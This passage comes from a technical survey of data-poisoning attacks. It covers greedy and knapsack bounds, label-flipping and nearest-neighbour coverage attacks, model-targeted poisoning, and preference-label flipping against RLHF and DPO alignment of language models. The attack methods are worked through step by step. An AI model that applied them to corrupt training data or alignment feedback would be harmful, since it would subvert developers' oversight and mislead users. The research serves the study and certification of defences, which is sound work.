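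- Greedy still has 1 − q to spend. It skips part of R only when its purchases since Q, together with what remains of R, cost more than 1 − q. Each unit it has spent by then has bought at least as much value as a unit spent on the remainder would. It therefore captures at least a fraction 1 − q/(1 − q) of what R would have added.

Combining these inequalities and solving for a gives

a ≥ (1 − q − q·e^(−q)) / (2 − 3q).

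The right-hand side falls steadily from 1/2 at q = 0 to exactly 1 − 1/√e at q = 1/2, so the guarantee holds in every case. Tang and colleagues also explain the 1999 error by Khuller and colleagues, who assumed that if the finished greedy set costs at least half the budget, greedy had already spent half when it first skipped an element of the best set. Greedy may have spent much less by then and filled the budget later with poorer items.

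The true constant is a little higher than 39%. Tang and colleagues raised the guarantee to 40.5%, and Feldman, Nutov and Shoham then raised it to 42.7%. Kulik and colleagues found problems on which the algorithm gets no more than 42.945%. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*, settled the matter with a partly computer-assisted proof that the constant is 0.42944. Small changes to the procedure make a larger difference than these refinements:

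| Procedure | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| Gain per unit of cost alone | 0% |
| Stop at the first item that does not fit, then compare with the best single item | 35.8% |
| Skip items that do not fit, then compare with the best single item | 42.9% |
| At each stage of greedy, also try adding whichever one item helps most, and keep the best set found | 50% |
| Start from every set of up to two items and complete each by gain per unit of cost | 63.2% |

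The 50% version needs no more evaluations than plain greedy, so an attacker worried about the worst case has little reason to use plain greedy. The 63.2% version takes on the order of n⁴ evaluations, or about 10¹² for 1,000 messages.

The worst case is unlikely to matter for most poisoning attacks. In Baliga and colleagues' worst examples, the best set includes two large items that each take up about 46% of the budget. Many small items duplicate parts of the best set and offer slightly more gain per unit of budget. Greedy picks those and then the one small item in the best set, after which neither large item fits. An attacker who makes many small changes avoids this problem. If no item takes up more than a fraction δ of the budget, greedy selection by gain per unit of budget alone reaches at least 1 − e^(−(1−δ)) of the optimum, which is 59% when δ is one tenth.

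This also limits the harm from Mei and Zhu's omission. In their label-flipping experiments, each flip cost between 1 and 10 and the budget was 700, so the greedy algorithm was guaranteed to reach almost 63% of the maximum even without the comparison. Their experiments on adding examples used equal costs, so the original 1978 guarantee applies.

### From the guarantee to an attack

Mei and Zhu's case for submodular poisoning comes down to an argument with three premises:

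1. The attacker's objective is submodular.
2. The greedy algorithm therefore comes close to the objective's maximum.
3. A high value of the objective means a successful attack.

If all three hold, near-optimal attacks are cheap to compute.

Whether the objective is submodular depends on the learner and on how the attacker measures success. Submodularity fails for the threshold learner from machine teaching, because the second of the teacher's two examples is worth more once the first is there. Either example alone leaves everything on the other side of the threshold undetermined. Poisoned examples that interact this way are complementary, meaning that they achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. The 2026 workshop paper on data valuation uses the same effect to build a learning problem in which no valuation method, including greedy selection, gets within any constant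 factor of the best set.

Somewhat reassuringly, the same paper finds that for a linear classifier, the value of extra data becomes approximately submodular once the learner has a large random sample that covers the relevant inputs, because a new example then tends to adjust an existing boundary instead of creating one. An attacker who adds a few examples to a large clean set is in a similar position. But the result concerns uncorrupted data and overall accuracy, so it doesn't establish the same property for poisoned data.

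The standard greedy guarantee also requires the objective to be monotone, which may not hold because an attacker's later changes could undo the effect of earlier ones. For a submodular objective that is not monotone, a randomized greedy method still guarantees 1/e, or about 37%, of the optimal value when costs are equal and the objective is never negative.

The second premise is a theorem for monotone objectives, but "close" can be misleading because the percentages apply to the improvement f(S), not to the attack loss that remains. Suppose the loss is 100 on clean data and the best attack reduces it to 10, an improvement of 90. The 63% guarantee means that greedy achieves an improvement of at least about 57, which could leave a loss of about 43, more than four times the best attack's. If the attack works only when the loss is below 20, the guarantee does not show that greedy will succeed.

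The link between the objective and the damage is less certain. Each of greedy's 9,955 evaluations could mean retraining the learner and measuring the result, but that would take a lot of computation for a large model. Attackers can instead use a surrogate objective, a quantity that is easier to compute and stands in for the attack's real effect on the learned model. Mei and Zhu do this for label flipping by scoring the altered labels against the target model, without retraining anything. They concede in a footnote that a low loss of this kind is "merely an encouragement" toward the target. The greedy guarantee then applies to the surrogate, and the retrained learner could miss the target even if an attacker maximized the surrogate exactly.

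## Flipping labels: an attack that reduces to a knapsack problem

Mei and Zhu's first attack suits someone who can change only labels, such as a dishonest annotator. The attacker has a target model h* and a budget L, and flipping the label of example i uses cᵢ of the budget.

### A separate gain for every label

Mei and Zhu's surrogate objective holds h* fixed and measures how badly it fits the altered labels:

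loss(D) = Σᵢ φ(yᵢ, h*(xᵢ)).

Up to a constant factor, this is the learner's training objective at h* without the regularizer, whose value at h* doesn't depend on the labels. When the loss is low, h* fits the poisoned labels well, so the learner is more likely to choose it, although another model may fit them even better.

Since h* is fixed, so are the scores h*(xᵢ). Flipping label i changes one term of the sum and leaves the others alone. If yᵢ is the original label, the attack loss falls by

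gᵢ = φ(yᵢ, h*(xᵢ)) − φ(−yᵢ, h*(xᵢ)).

This is the flip's gain. Flipping a set S lowers the loss by the sum of the gains in S, so the attacker has to solve

max Σ gᵢ over i in S, subject to Σ cᵢ ≤ L over i in S.

The objective is modular, the simplest kind of submodular function, because no flip affects another's gain. If the attacker discards the examples with negative gains at the start, the objective is also monotone.

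Mei and Zhu point out that this derivation does not require a convex loss, so it covers many binary classifiers besides their two examples. The attack also takes very little computation, since it needs only one gain calculation per training example.

### Which labels are worth flipping

Let m = y·h*(x) be an example's margin under the target model, using its original label. With the logistic loss, the gain is

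g = log(1 + exp(−m)) − log(1 + exp(m)) = −m,

because 1 + exp(m) equals exp(m) times 1 + exp(−m), which makes the second logarithm larger than the first by exactly m. The gain is therefore positive only when the target model contradicts the original label, and the stronger the contradiction, the larger the gain.

The hinge loss gives

- g = 1 − m when m ≤ −1,
- g = −2m when m is between −1 and 1,
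- g = −(1 + m) when m ≥ 1.

Here too, only contradicted examples have positive gains, and the gain falls as the margin rises. Both losses therefore rank the labels identically for a given h* if every flip has the same cost, but the rankings can differ if the costs are unequal.

Take the spam filter with weights of 1 for "buy", 0.5 for "watch" and −2 for "meeting". Suppose the attacker wants to lower the weight of "watch" to −2.5 and keep the other two. Five training messages have these gains:

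| Message | Words | Label | Cost | Margin under h* | Logistic gain | Hinge gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | watch, meeting | spam | 5 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| B | watch | spam | 3 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| C | buy, watch | spam | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| D | buy | spam | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| E | meeting | legitimate | 2 | 2 | −2 | −3 |

The labels of D and E match the target model's predictions, so flipping them would only make the model fit worse. With a budget of 5, the attacker can flip A alone, or B and C together. Under the logistic loss, A is better, at 4.5 against 4.0. Under the hinge loss, B and C are better, at 6.0 against 5.5, because each strongly contradicted example is worth one unit more than under the logistic loss, which favours flipping two labels over one.

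### Solving the knapsack

Choosing items with different values and weights to fit a limited capacity is the knapsack problem. It is NP-hard, but when the costs are whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it exactly. The method goes through the examples one at a time and records best(i, b), the highest total gain available from the first i examples with a budget of b:

best(i, b) = max{ best(i − 1, b), best(i − 1, b − cᵢ) + gᵢ }.

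The first option leaves label i unchanged. The second flips it, which is possible only if cᵢ is at most b. In the logistic example, with a budget of 5, flipping C and B gains a total of 4.0. Flipping A alone uses the whole budget and gains 4.5, so when the method reaches A, it compares the two totals and keeps 4.5.

For n examples this takes about nL steps, or fewer than 500,000 for 699 examples and a budget of 700. This is compatible with the problem being NP-hard because the number of steps grows with the value of L, not with its number of digits. Measuring the same costs ten times more finely makes L ten times larger and the calculation ten times longer, though a poisoning attacker rarely needs such precision.

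The greedy algorithm is faster still and usually almost as good. In the example it takes C first, at 1.5 per unit of cost. A is next, at 0.9, but no longer fits, so the algorithm takes B and ends with 4.0. To bound the loss, suppose the attacker could flip a fraction of a label. The best plan would then follow the greedy order and use the remaining budget on part of the first label that doesn't fit, which here gives 1.5 + (4/5) × 4.5 = 5.1. No set of whole flips can do better, so the greedy algorithm always falls short of the best set by less than the gain of that one label.

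An attack of a hundred similar flips therefore loses about 1% at most. Mei and Zhu say that their problem is a knapsack problem but cite only the general 39% guarantee for submodular functions, which greatly understates how well the algorithm performs in this case.

### Reversing one weight in breast-cancer data

Mei and Zhu tested the attack on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data set, which has 699 records, each with nine numeric features and a label of benign or malignant. They attacked logistic regression and an SVM separately, choosing these learners because experts often interpret their weights.

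Mei and Zhu arbitrarily chose the feature "Normal Nucleoli". Both learners gave it a positive weight when trained on the clean data, which in this setup associates the feature with a benign result. The target model reversed the sign of that weight and kept the other eight weights unchanged. Mei and Zhu drew the cost of each flip at random between 1 and 10 and set a budget of 700, which they call generous. At the average cost of 5.5, that allows about 127 flips, or 18% of the labels.

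They compared greedy selection with two baselines. One flipped labels at random until the budget ran out, and the other chose at random among labels with positive gains. Greedy raised the objective quickly for both learners, while random choice among positive gains raised it slowly and fully random choice lowered it. These results are unsurprising, because only greedy tried to maximize the objective. In the plots, greedy's total runs into the hundreds and single gains are small by comparison, so an exact knapsack solver could have improved on greedy's total by a few percent at most.

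The retrained learners' weights are a better test. The weight for Normal Nucleoli moved towards the target much faster under the greedy attack than under either baseline. The other eight weights kept their signs and changed by at most 0.2, which is not negligible, since the plots suggest that the attacked weight started at only about 0.5 or less. Still, the attack did roughly what the attacker wanted, with fairly limited side effects. Mei and Zhu don't report how it affected accuracy, and one feature of one small data set is weak evidence for how the surrogate performs elsewhere.

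### Earlier attacks on labels

Mei and Zhu write that they know of no earlier work on label-flipping attacks, so they compare their attack only with random choices. But their bibliography includes Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, which already has a cost for each flip and a total budget. That paper cites Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, who had attacked SVMs with a heuristic for choosing flips.

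The 2012 attacker has no target model and wants the retrained SVM to make as many errors as possible. Xiao and colleagues state this as a bilevel problem and show that brute force is impractical. They ran a program to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation. They also reject greedy selection based on the current classifier, because each flip may change the classifier.

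Their algorithm, ALFA, looks for altered labels that fit a new classifier well and the original one badly. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the labels fixed, it trains the new classifier.
2. With the new classifier fixed, it chooses the flips that most favour the new classifier over the original, within the budget. It allows fractional flips at this stage.

The two steps usually converge after five to ten rounds, and ALFA then flips the labels with the largest fractions. The second step is a fractional knapsack problem, so ALFA already had the additive structure of Mei and Zhu's attack in 2012. The main difference is that ALFA keeps revising its target as the labels change.

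ALFA also evaluates each flip by comparing two classifiers, while Mei and Zhu look only at the target. The clean filter already gives message A in the table a score of −1.5, so its loss on A is also lower with the flipped label. Flipping A therefore does less to set the target apart from the clean filter than its gain of 4.5 suggests. The two filters differ by 3 in their weight for "watch" and agree on the other words, so with the logistic loss, comparing them gives A, B and C the same value of 3, and the best flips are the ones that use the least of the attacker's budget.

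Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with random flips and with two simple rules, one that flips the examples nearest to the original boundary and one that flips those furthest from it. On an artificial data set with 100 training points, 20 random flips raised a linear SVM's error from 1.8% to 1.9%. The furthest-first rule raised it to 9.5%, and ALFA raised it to 21.8%.

Furthest-first is close to a special case of Mei and Zhu's attack. If the target is the original classifier with every prediction reversed, the examples with the largest gains are those it got right by the widest margin. When costs are equal and we exclude the examples the original classifier got wrong, furthest-first flips the same labels. Its results therefore show how a fixed target compares with one that adapts to the learner.

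On ten real data sets, ALFA's advantage depended on the type of SVM. Xiao and colleagues measured what share of 200 training labels each method had to flip to raise the SVM's error to 50%, no better than guessing. For SVMs with a radial basis function kernel, which can have curved boundaries, ALFA needed the fewest flips on every data set, between 2% and 22% of the labels, compared with 4% to 32% for furthest-first. For linear SVMs, it needed the fewest on only four of the ten data sets and tied for the fewest on one more, although Xiao and colleagues report that ALFA flips fewer labels with both kernels. The fixed target did about as well as ALFA in the linear case, which is the case Mei and Zhu's experiment covers.

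Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, an overlapping group, later tested more heuristics on linear and non-linear SVMs in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015). Label flipping did less damage in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), where flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 percentage points on MNIST and by 5 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Both tasks have ten classes, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the SVM results. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less accuracy than the linear models.

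### The fewest flips that change a prediction

Recent papers often study the reverse problem of how few flips an attack needs. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one test point, such as the attacker's own loan application. The attacker knows that the victim uses a linear classifier but not how the victim trains it. The attack counts as successful if some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the test point the desired label.

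For any one target classifier, the attacker simply flips every example that it contradicts. The hard part is finding the linear classifier that gives the desired prediction and contradicts the fewest examples. Gupta and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete, using the vertex cover problem of guards and corridors. They turn each junction and each corridor into a training example, so that to change the prediction the attacker must flip the label of a junction at one end or the other of every corridor. (The attacker could flip a corridor's own label instead, but this never reduces the total number of flips.) Mei and Zhu's problem is much easier because the attacker has already chosen h*.

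Gupta and colleagues therefore computed upper and lower limits on the number of flips. For the upper limit, they added many copies of the test point with the desired label, trained a classifier and counted the original examples whose labels differed from its predictions. For the lower limit, they divided the data into small parts, found the exact minimum number of flips for each part and added the results.

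On 15 data sets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the labels, for handwritten digits, to 31%, for loan applications. In one case, relabelling two zeros as fours made a linear classifier classify another zero as a four. The lower limits were much weaker, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the data sets, so the minimum number of flips could often be far below the upper limit.

A small number of flips may also fail in practice, because the victim can train a different classifier from the one the attacker found. The classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained on the poisoned labels made the desired prediction more than 90% of the time on eight data sets, but only 17% on the digits.

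For some learners, the prediction itself is a sum with one term per label. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, study neural networks so wide that they behave like a kernel SVM, which scores a new input by its similarity Qᵢ to each training example:

score = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ Qᵢ.

In general, the weights αᵢ depend on all the labels, so one flip can change every term. The training setting C caps each αᵢ, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that if C is small enough, every αᵢ reaches this cap whatever the labels are. The sign of the score then depends only on Σ yᵢQᵢ, and flipping a label reverses the sign of one term. To change a prediction with as few flips as possible, the attacker flips the labels whose terms support it, largest term first, until the sum changes sign. For two classes, this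 greedy selection is exactly optimal, and it acts on the real prediction instead of a surrogate.

They use this result mainly to certify how many flips a model can withstand. It describes ordinary networks imperfectly, because a small C amounts to strong regularization, which can reduce accuracy, and networks match kernel SVMs exactly only at infinite width.

An attacker who can alter labels during training can also assign a separate value to each flip. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attacker who intercepts the data and may flip a fixed share of the labels under their control in each round. The full effect of a flip depends on all later training, so the attacker looks only one step ahead, choosing labels that push the model away from where honest training would take it, or towards a target. If the attacker measures this push along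 a fixed direction, it is a sum over examples, but the attacker has to recalculate the terms every round because the model changes.

### Preference labels for language models

Language model developers often collect labels by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these preferences to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. A dishonest annotator can always choose the worse answer, but usually can't rewrite either one.

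The standard preference model converts the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability with the same formula as logistic regression. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison is a logistic regression example whose features are the difference dᵢ between the two answers' features, and flipping the preference flips the example's label.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, use this to make existing attacks cheaper. Let pᵢ be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer in comparison i. At the learned weights w,

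Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ = Σᵢ σ(w·dᵢ)dᵢ.

The labels appear only in the sum on the left, so any two labellings with the same sum produce the same reward model. For example, with one feature, flipping three comparisons with differences of 1, 1 and 2 has the same effect as flipping a single comparison with a difference of 4.

This makes finding the smallest equivalent attack a linear program, if the attacker can change each pᵢ by any fraction. The program has one equation per feature and one unknown per comparison, so a data set with many more comparisons than features leaves plenty of room to shrink the attack. A reward model with more features is harder to attack with small changes. Unlike Mei and Zhu's surrogate, the method keeps the learned model exactly the same until the attacker rounds the fractions to whole labels.

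Kusaka and colleagues applied it to RLHFPoison, an attack that flips 5% of preference labels to make a model's answers longer. They tested three language models with about 3,000 to 5,000 features each. Their method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, and 8% to 13% fewer on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. It did not reduce the number of flips on a set of 3,820 comparisons, where the features outnumbered the training examples.

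The reduced attack was sometimes weaker than the original. On HH-RLHF, the original made answers from Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, 55% longer, while the reduced version made them only 27% longer. For Llama-2-13b, the largest, the increase fell from 163% to 127%. Rounding may explain part of the difference, as may the theory's assumption of fixed features, since DPO retrained the whole network in these tests.

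Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, aim directly for a chosen target model. They study DPO for models whose scores are linear in fixed features. As in Mei and Zhu's logistic attack, flipping an example's label changes its loss by exactly its margin. Here the margin is linear in the model's weights, so its gradient is constant, and each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector vᵢ regardless of the current weights.

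The target becomes the learned model when the gradient there is zero. If g† is the gradient of the clean training objective at the target, the attacker needs a set of flips with

Σ vᵢ = −g†.

The objective is a sum, like Mei and Zhu's sum of gains, but its terms are now vectors that must add up to a particular total, which makes the problem NP-hard. The value of a flip also depends on which other flips are chosen. Suppose the attacker needs a total shift of (2, 0) and two flips contribute (1, 2) and (1, −2). Either one alone increases the distance to the goal from 2 to about 2.24, but together they reach it exactly. The flips are complementary, so if the attacker measures success by the remaining distance, the objective is neither modular nor submodular. A greedy rule that requires every step to reduce the distance would take neither flip.

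Yang and colleagues' greedy method avoids this trap by choosing the flip whose direction best matches the shift still needed, even if it temporarily increases the distance. They prove that it finds the right flips when the vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. In a test on 50 real comparisons, it found all seven flips of a planted attack in about 0.14 milliseconds, and retraining on the flipped labels produced a model close to the target. But they had built the target from those seven flips, so the test doesn't show how often an attacker could reach a target that wasn't built from known flips.

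They also derive a minimum number of flips that any method needs. No flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β, where β is a DPO setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Reaching the target exactly therefore takes at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. The length of each shift is known before training. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use it to defend against attacks by removing or downweighting the comparisons whose flips could do the most damage.

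## Does the learner arrive at the target model?

The label-flipping objective of Mei and Zhu only encourages the learner toward the target, because it scores one fixed model, h*, while the learner searches all the models available to it. The learner returns h* only if no other model h does better on the poisoned set:

Σᵢ φ(yᵢ, h*(xᵢ)) + nΩ(h*) ≤ Σᵢ φ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)) + nΩ(h), for every h.

The attacker's flips lower the first sum, which is all that the objective measures. But each flip also changes the sum on the right, and may lower it just as much for a rival model. A regularizer that strongly penalizes large weights may also lead the learner to choose another model over h*, even when every label agrees with h*.

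Suppose a learner has ten training examples, all labelled positive, and always predicts the majority label, choosing positive in a tie. The attacker wants it to predict negative. Each label flipped lowers the target model's loss by the same amount, so the objective rises in ten equal steps. After five flips the objective is at half its maximum, but the learner still predicts positive for every input. The sixth flip changes every prediction to negative, and the last four raise the objective without changing any predictions.

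Guaranteeing a fraction of the objective therefore does not guarantee any fraction of the effect. With a budget of six flips, four would satisfy a 63% guarantee, but the attack would fail completely.

An attacker who maximizes the objective can also overshoot the target. In the one-word filter, five flips give "watch" a weight of −0.41. If the target weight is −0.41, it disagrees with all nine spam labels, so every flip has a gain of 0.41, even after the learner has reached the target. An attacker with a budget of nine would then flip all nine labels.

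Retraining once on the altered labels would reveal either failure. It wouldn't tell the attacker which flips to make instead.

### Adding examples until the learner arrives

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) closed the gap for attackers who add examples, in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. Their attack repeats two steps:

1. Train the learner on the clean set and the poison so far.
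2. Among all possible examples, find the one on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most, and add it.

Because the attacker retrains the learner each time, every new example works against the model that the learner currently prefers to the target.

For example, a learner might receive readings between 0 and 1 and return their average, which is the value with the smallest total squared error. The clean set is ten readings of 0, and the target is 0.5. As long as the average is below 0.5, a reading of 1 favours the target most, so the attacker adds ones. After k additions, the average is k/(10 + k), which reaches 0.5 when k = 10.

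Suya and colleagues proved that after T additions, at least one of the models trained along the way is within ε of the target, where

ε = (α(T) + G) / (γT).

Here ε is the most by which the model's loss exceeds the target's on any possible example. G is the extra training objective of the target on the clean set, compared with the clean model and summed over the examples. γ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the learner. The term α(T) comes from the theory of online learning and grows no faster than log T, so ε shrinks towards zero at a rate of log T/T. (The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, 1/√T, and the formula in its main text omits the regularizer's part of G, which the proof includes.)

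The theorem requires a convex loss that changes at a limited rate and a strongly convex regularizer, such as a penalty on squared weights. A strongly convex loss with any convex regularizer also works. The target must be attainable, meaning some training set would make the learner return it. The attacker must also know the clean set and the training process, and be free to add any possible example with any label.

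Suya and colleagues also derived a minimum number of poisoned examples. For the learner to prefer the target θ* to a rival θ, the poison has to outweigh the target's extra loss on the clean set. Each poisoned example can contribute at most the largest possible gap between the two models' losses. Without a regularizer, this gives

number of examples ≥ (L(θ*) − L(θ)) / max [l(θ; x, y) − l(θ*; x, y)],

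where L is the total loss on the clean set, l is the loss on one example, and the maximum is over all possible examples. The bound holds for every rival, so one can try many and keep the highest result. In the example with the readings, comparing the target with the clean average of 0 gives only 3.3. Rivals just below 0.5 bring the bound arbitrarily close to ten, the number that the attack used.

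In one experiment, an SVM was trained on 15,682 records to predict whether a person had a high income. The attacker wanted it to misclassify a group of low earners, all of whom the clean model had classified correctly. The attack added 1,866 examples and lowered accuracy on the group to 0.5%. No attack could have produced the same model with fewer than 1,667. In another experiment, on images of the digits 1 and 7, the attack added 5,458 examples to a clean set of 13,007 and raised an SVM's error from 1.1% to about 10%. The minimum there was 3,850, so the attack was further from the minimum than in the income experiment.

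Accuracy on the low earners fell little at first, much as in the majority vote. The first fifth of the poison lowered it from 100% to 98.4%, and the second fifth lowered it to 51.6%.

*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to intelligent transport systems. Its proof also assumes that the target is attainable and that the solution is unique and changes at a limited rate as the data change.

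### The choice of target

An attacker rarely cares about particular weights. The target model stands in for a practical goal, such as getting a group of people misclassified, and many other models might also achieve that goal.

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked linear SVMs, trying several targets for each group. They counted an attack as successful if the learner misclassified at least half of the group. Groups were much easier to attack when the target's loss on the clean data was only slightly above the clean model's. In most cases, the successful attack used close to the minimum number of examples for whichever of the tried targets needed the fewest. They conclude that attackers would gain more from considering other targets than from improving the attack method.

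They also tried a second round, in which the attacker targeted the model reached in the first. This produced the smallest attack in 30% of cases on artificial data, but in only 3 of 2,736 cases on the income data. Since a different target may need a smaller attack, the lower bound for one target is not a lower bound for the attacker's real goal. Finding the best target can itself be a hard problem, as Gupta and colleagues proved for label flips that change a single prediction.

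### Targets that take too much poison

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison a target requires. Let ε now be the number of poisoned examples per clean example. They call a target w reachable if some choice of poison makes the training gradient zero there:

g(clean) + ε·g(poison) = 0,

where g is the average gradient of the loss at w. For a convex learner with a single best model, this means that the learner arrives, but a neural network may still end up elsewhere.

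For logistic regression without a regularizer, taking the inner product of this equation with w reveals a threshold. An example with margin m under the target contributes

−m / (1 + exp(m)).

If the clean set's average contribution c is positive, the poison has to cancel it with negative contributions. But no example can contribute less than about −0.278, which happens at a margin of about 1.28. An example with a smaller margin has little leverage, and the target already fits one with a larger margin so well that it hardly affects training. The attacker therefore needs

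ε ≥ τ = c / 0.278.

In the one-word filter, a target weight of −2.20 gives c ≈ 1.76 and τ ≈ 6.3, so the attacker has to add at least 64 messages to the original ten. That assumes the feature can take any value. If it has to be 1 whenever a message contains "watch", the attacker has to add 80 legitimate messages, because log(9/81) ≈ −2.20. The attacker can also reach the same weight by flipping eight labels.

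For linear classifiers with two classes, exceeding the threshold is both necessary and sufficient for the learner to arrive at the target model, provided the attacker can choose any features and labels. If the poison is restricted, there are more than two classes, or the model is a neural network, exceeding the threshold is necessary but not sufficient. Least-squares regression has no threshold, because a single example with extreme enough values can have arbitrarily large influence.

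Lu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They made harmful targets by changing the models' weights directly, then searched for poison that would lead training to those weights. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, and amounts of poison are relative to the size of the clean set.

| Learner and data | Estimated threshold | Loss with 3% poison | Loss with 10% poison | Loss with 100% poison | Loss at the target itself |
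|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18 network, CIFAR-10 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34 network, TinyImageNet | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

These thresholds are estimates from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more predictive. The limits they proved for tasks with more classes are about a quarter as high on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about an eleventh as high on TinyImageNet. Even so, 10% poison, well below the proved limit of about 29% for logistic regression, did 90% of the target's damage. An attacker who can't reach the target still gets most of the effect here, unlike in the majority vote.

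However, the poison in these tests could have feature values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the logistic regression loss with 10% poison fell from 63.8 points to 26.8.

Exceeding the threshold does not ensure success against a neural network. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the threshold to attacks that try to get one chosen image misclassified as a particular class. The attacker could make only imperceptible changes to training images and could not change their labels. Poison made up 1% of the training set and the average estimated thresholds were all below 0.4%, but many attacks still failed. For images of planes, the average success rate was 79%, with 59% of the attacks working in every trial and 17% working in fewer than two trials in five.

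The threshold was still a useful guide to difficulty. For each of the ten image classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest false label to induce with the hardest. The easier label had the lower average threshold in eight classes and the higher one in the other two, dogs and horses.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) found similar variation in attacks on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. In one simulated task, poisoning caused much of the harm that the target model would cause, but in another it fell well short. The attacker chooses a harmful target first, without considering how easily poisoned data can produce it.

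### Optimizing the trained model directly

An attacker with enough computing power does not need a target model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a small change to the training data would affect the final model's performance by differentiating through every step of training. Storing all the intermediate states would take too much memory, so the method saves a few and reruns parts of training to recover the rest. The researchers also had to modify the training procedure, because gradients through standard training were often infinite or unhelpful.

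Their attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from 92% to 78%. In the same comparison, the attack by Lu and colleagues lowered it only to 91%, though they had measured drops of at least 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 in their own experiments. The strength of a target-based attack evidently depends heavily on the experimental setup.

Optimizing an attack's real effect with gradient steps does not restore the greedy guarantee, because the steps may stop at an attack that is far from the best. Engstrom and colleagues replace the choice between whole examples with a continuous weight on each one, so an attacker who must flip or add whole examples still has to round the weights. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also defines the attacker's objective on the final trained model.

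Label flipping is the only one of Mei and Zhu's two original attacks with a gap between the objective and the learned model. Their other attack, on nearest-neighbour classifiers, maximizes the share of future inputs whose predicted label changes. A 1NN learner does not search over models, so the attacker can work out its predictions directly. If the attacker knows what the future inputs will look like, an attack guaranteed to reach a given fraction of the best objective value will also change at least that fraction of the most predictions any attack could change.

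## Adding examples: coverage attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers and recommender systems

Mei and Zhu's second attack targets a 1NN classifier. The attacker has a pool of candidate examples, such as ordinary-looking documents, and adds some of them to the training set, all with a positive label. This suits an attacker who wants only false positives. An attacker who wants false negatives can swap the two labels.

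Let S be the set of added examples, and let R(S) be the set of inputs whose predicted label changes as a result. The attacker tries to maximize p(R(S)), the share of future inputs that fall in R(S), within a budget that limits the total cost of S.

### Why the changed regions form a union

With D⁺ and D⁻ now the positive and negative examples in the clean set, 1NN labels an input x positive when d(x, D⁺) < d(x, D⁻). Adding positive examples can shorten the first distance but has no effect on the second, so an input that was already positive stays positive. A negative input changes exactly when some added example is closer to it than every stored negative:

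R(S) = {x : d(x, S) < d(x, D⁻) ≤ d(x, D⁺)}.

The distance d(x, S) is below a limit exactly when at least one member of S is closer to x than that limit. An input therefore belongs to R(S) if and only if at least one member of S would have changed its prediction alone:

R(S) = ⋃ R({z}) over z in S.

This is the sensor problem again, with added examples in place of sensors and future inputs in place of rooms. The objective p(R(S)) is a weighted coverage function, so it is monotone and submodular.

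The union also makes the attack easy to compute. A candidate's region R({z}) depends only on the clean data, so the attacker can compute it once. Given a sample of future inputs, the attacker finds each input's distance to the nearest stored negative and lists the candidates closer to the input than that. The greedy algorithm then only has to count how many inputs each candidate would capture that no chosen candidate already has.

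### Three candidates on a line

Suppose future inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The training set has negatives at 0 and 8, and its positives are too far away to matter. The attacker's pool contains points at 2, 3 and 6. A positive example at 2 captures every input from 1 to 5, because those inputs are closer to 2 than to 0 or 8.

| Added points | Inputs captured | Total length |
|---|---|---|
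| 2 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 to 5.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 to 7 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 to 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 1.5 to 7 | 5.5 |
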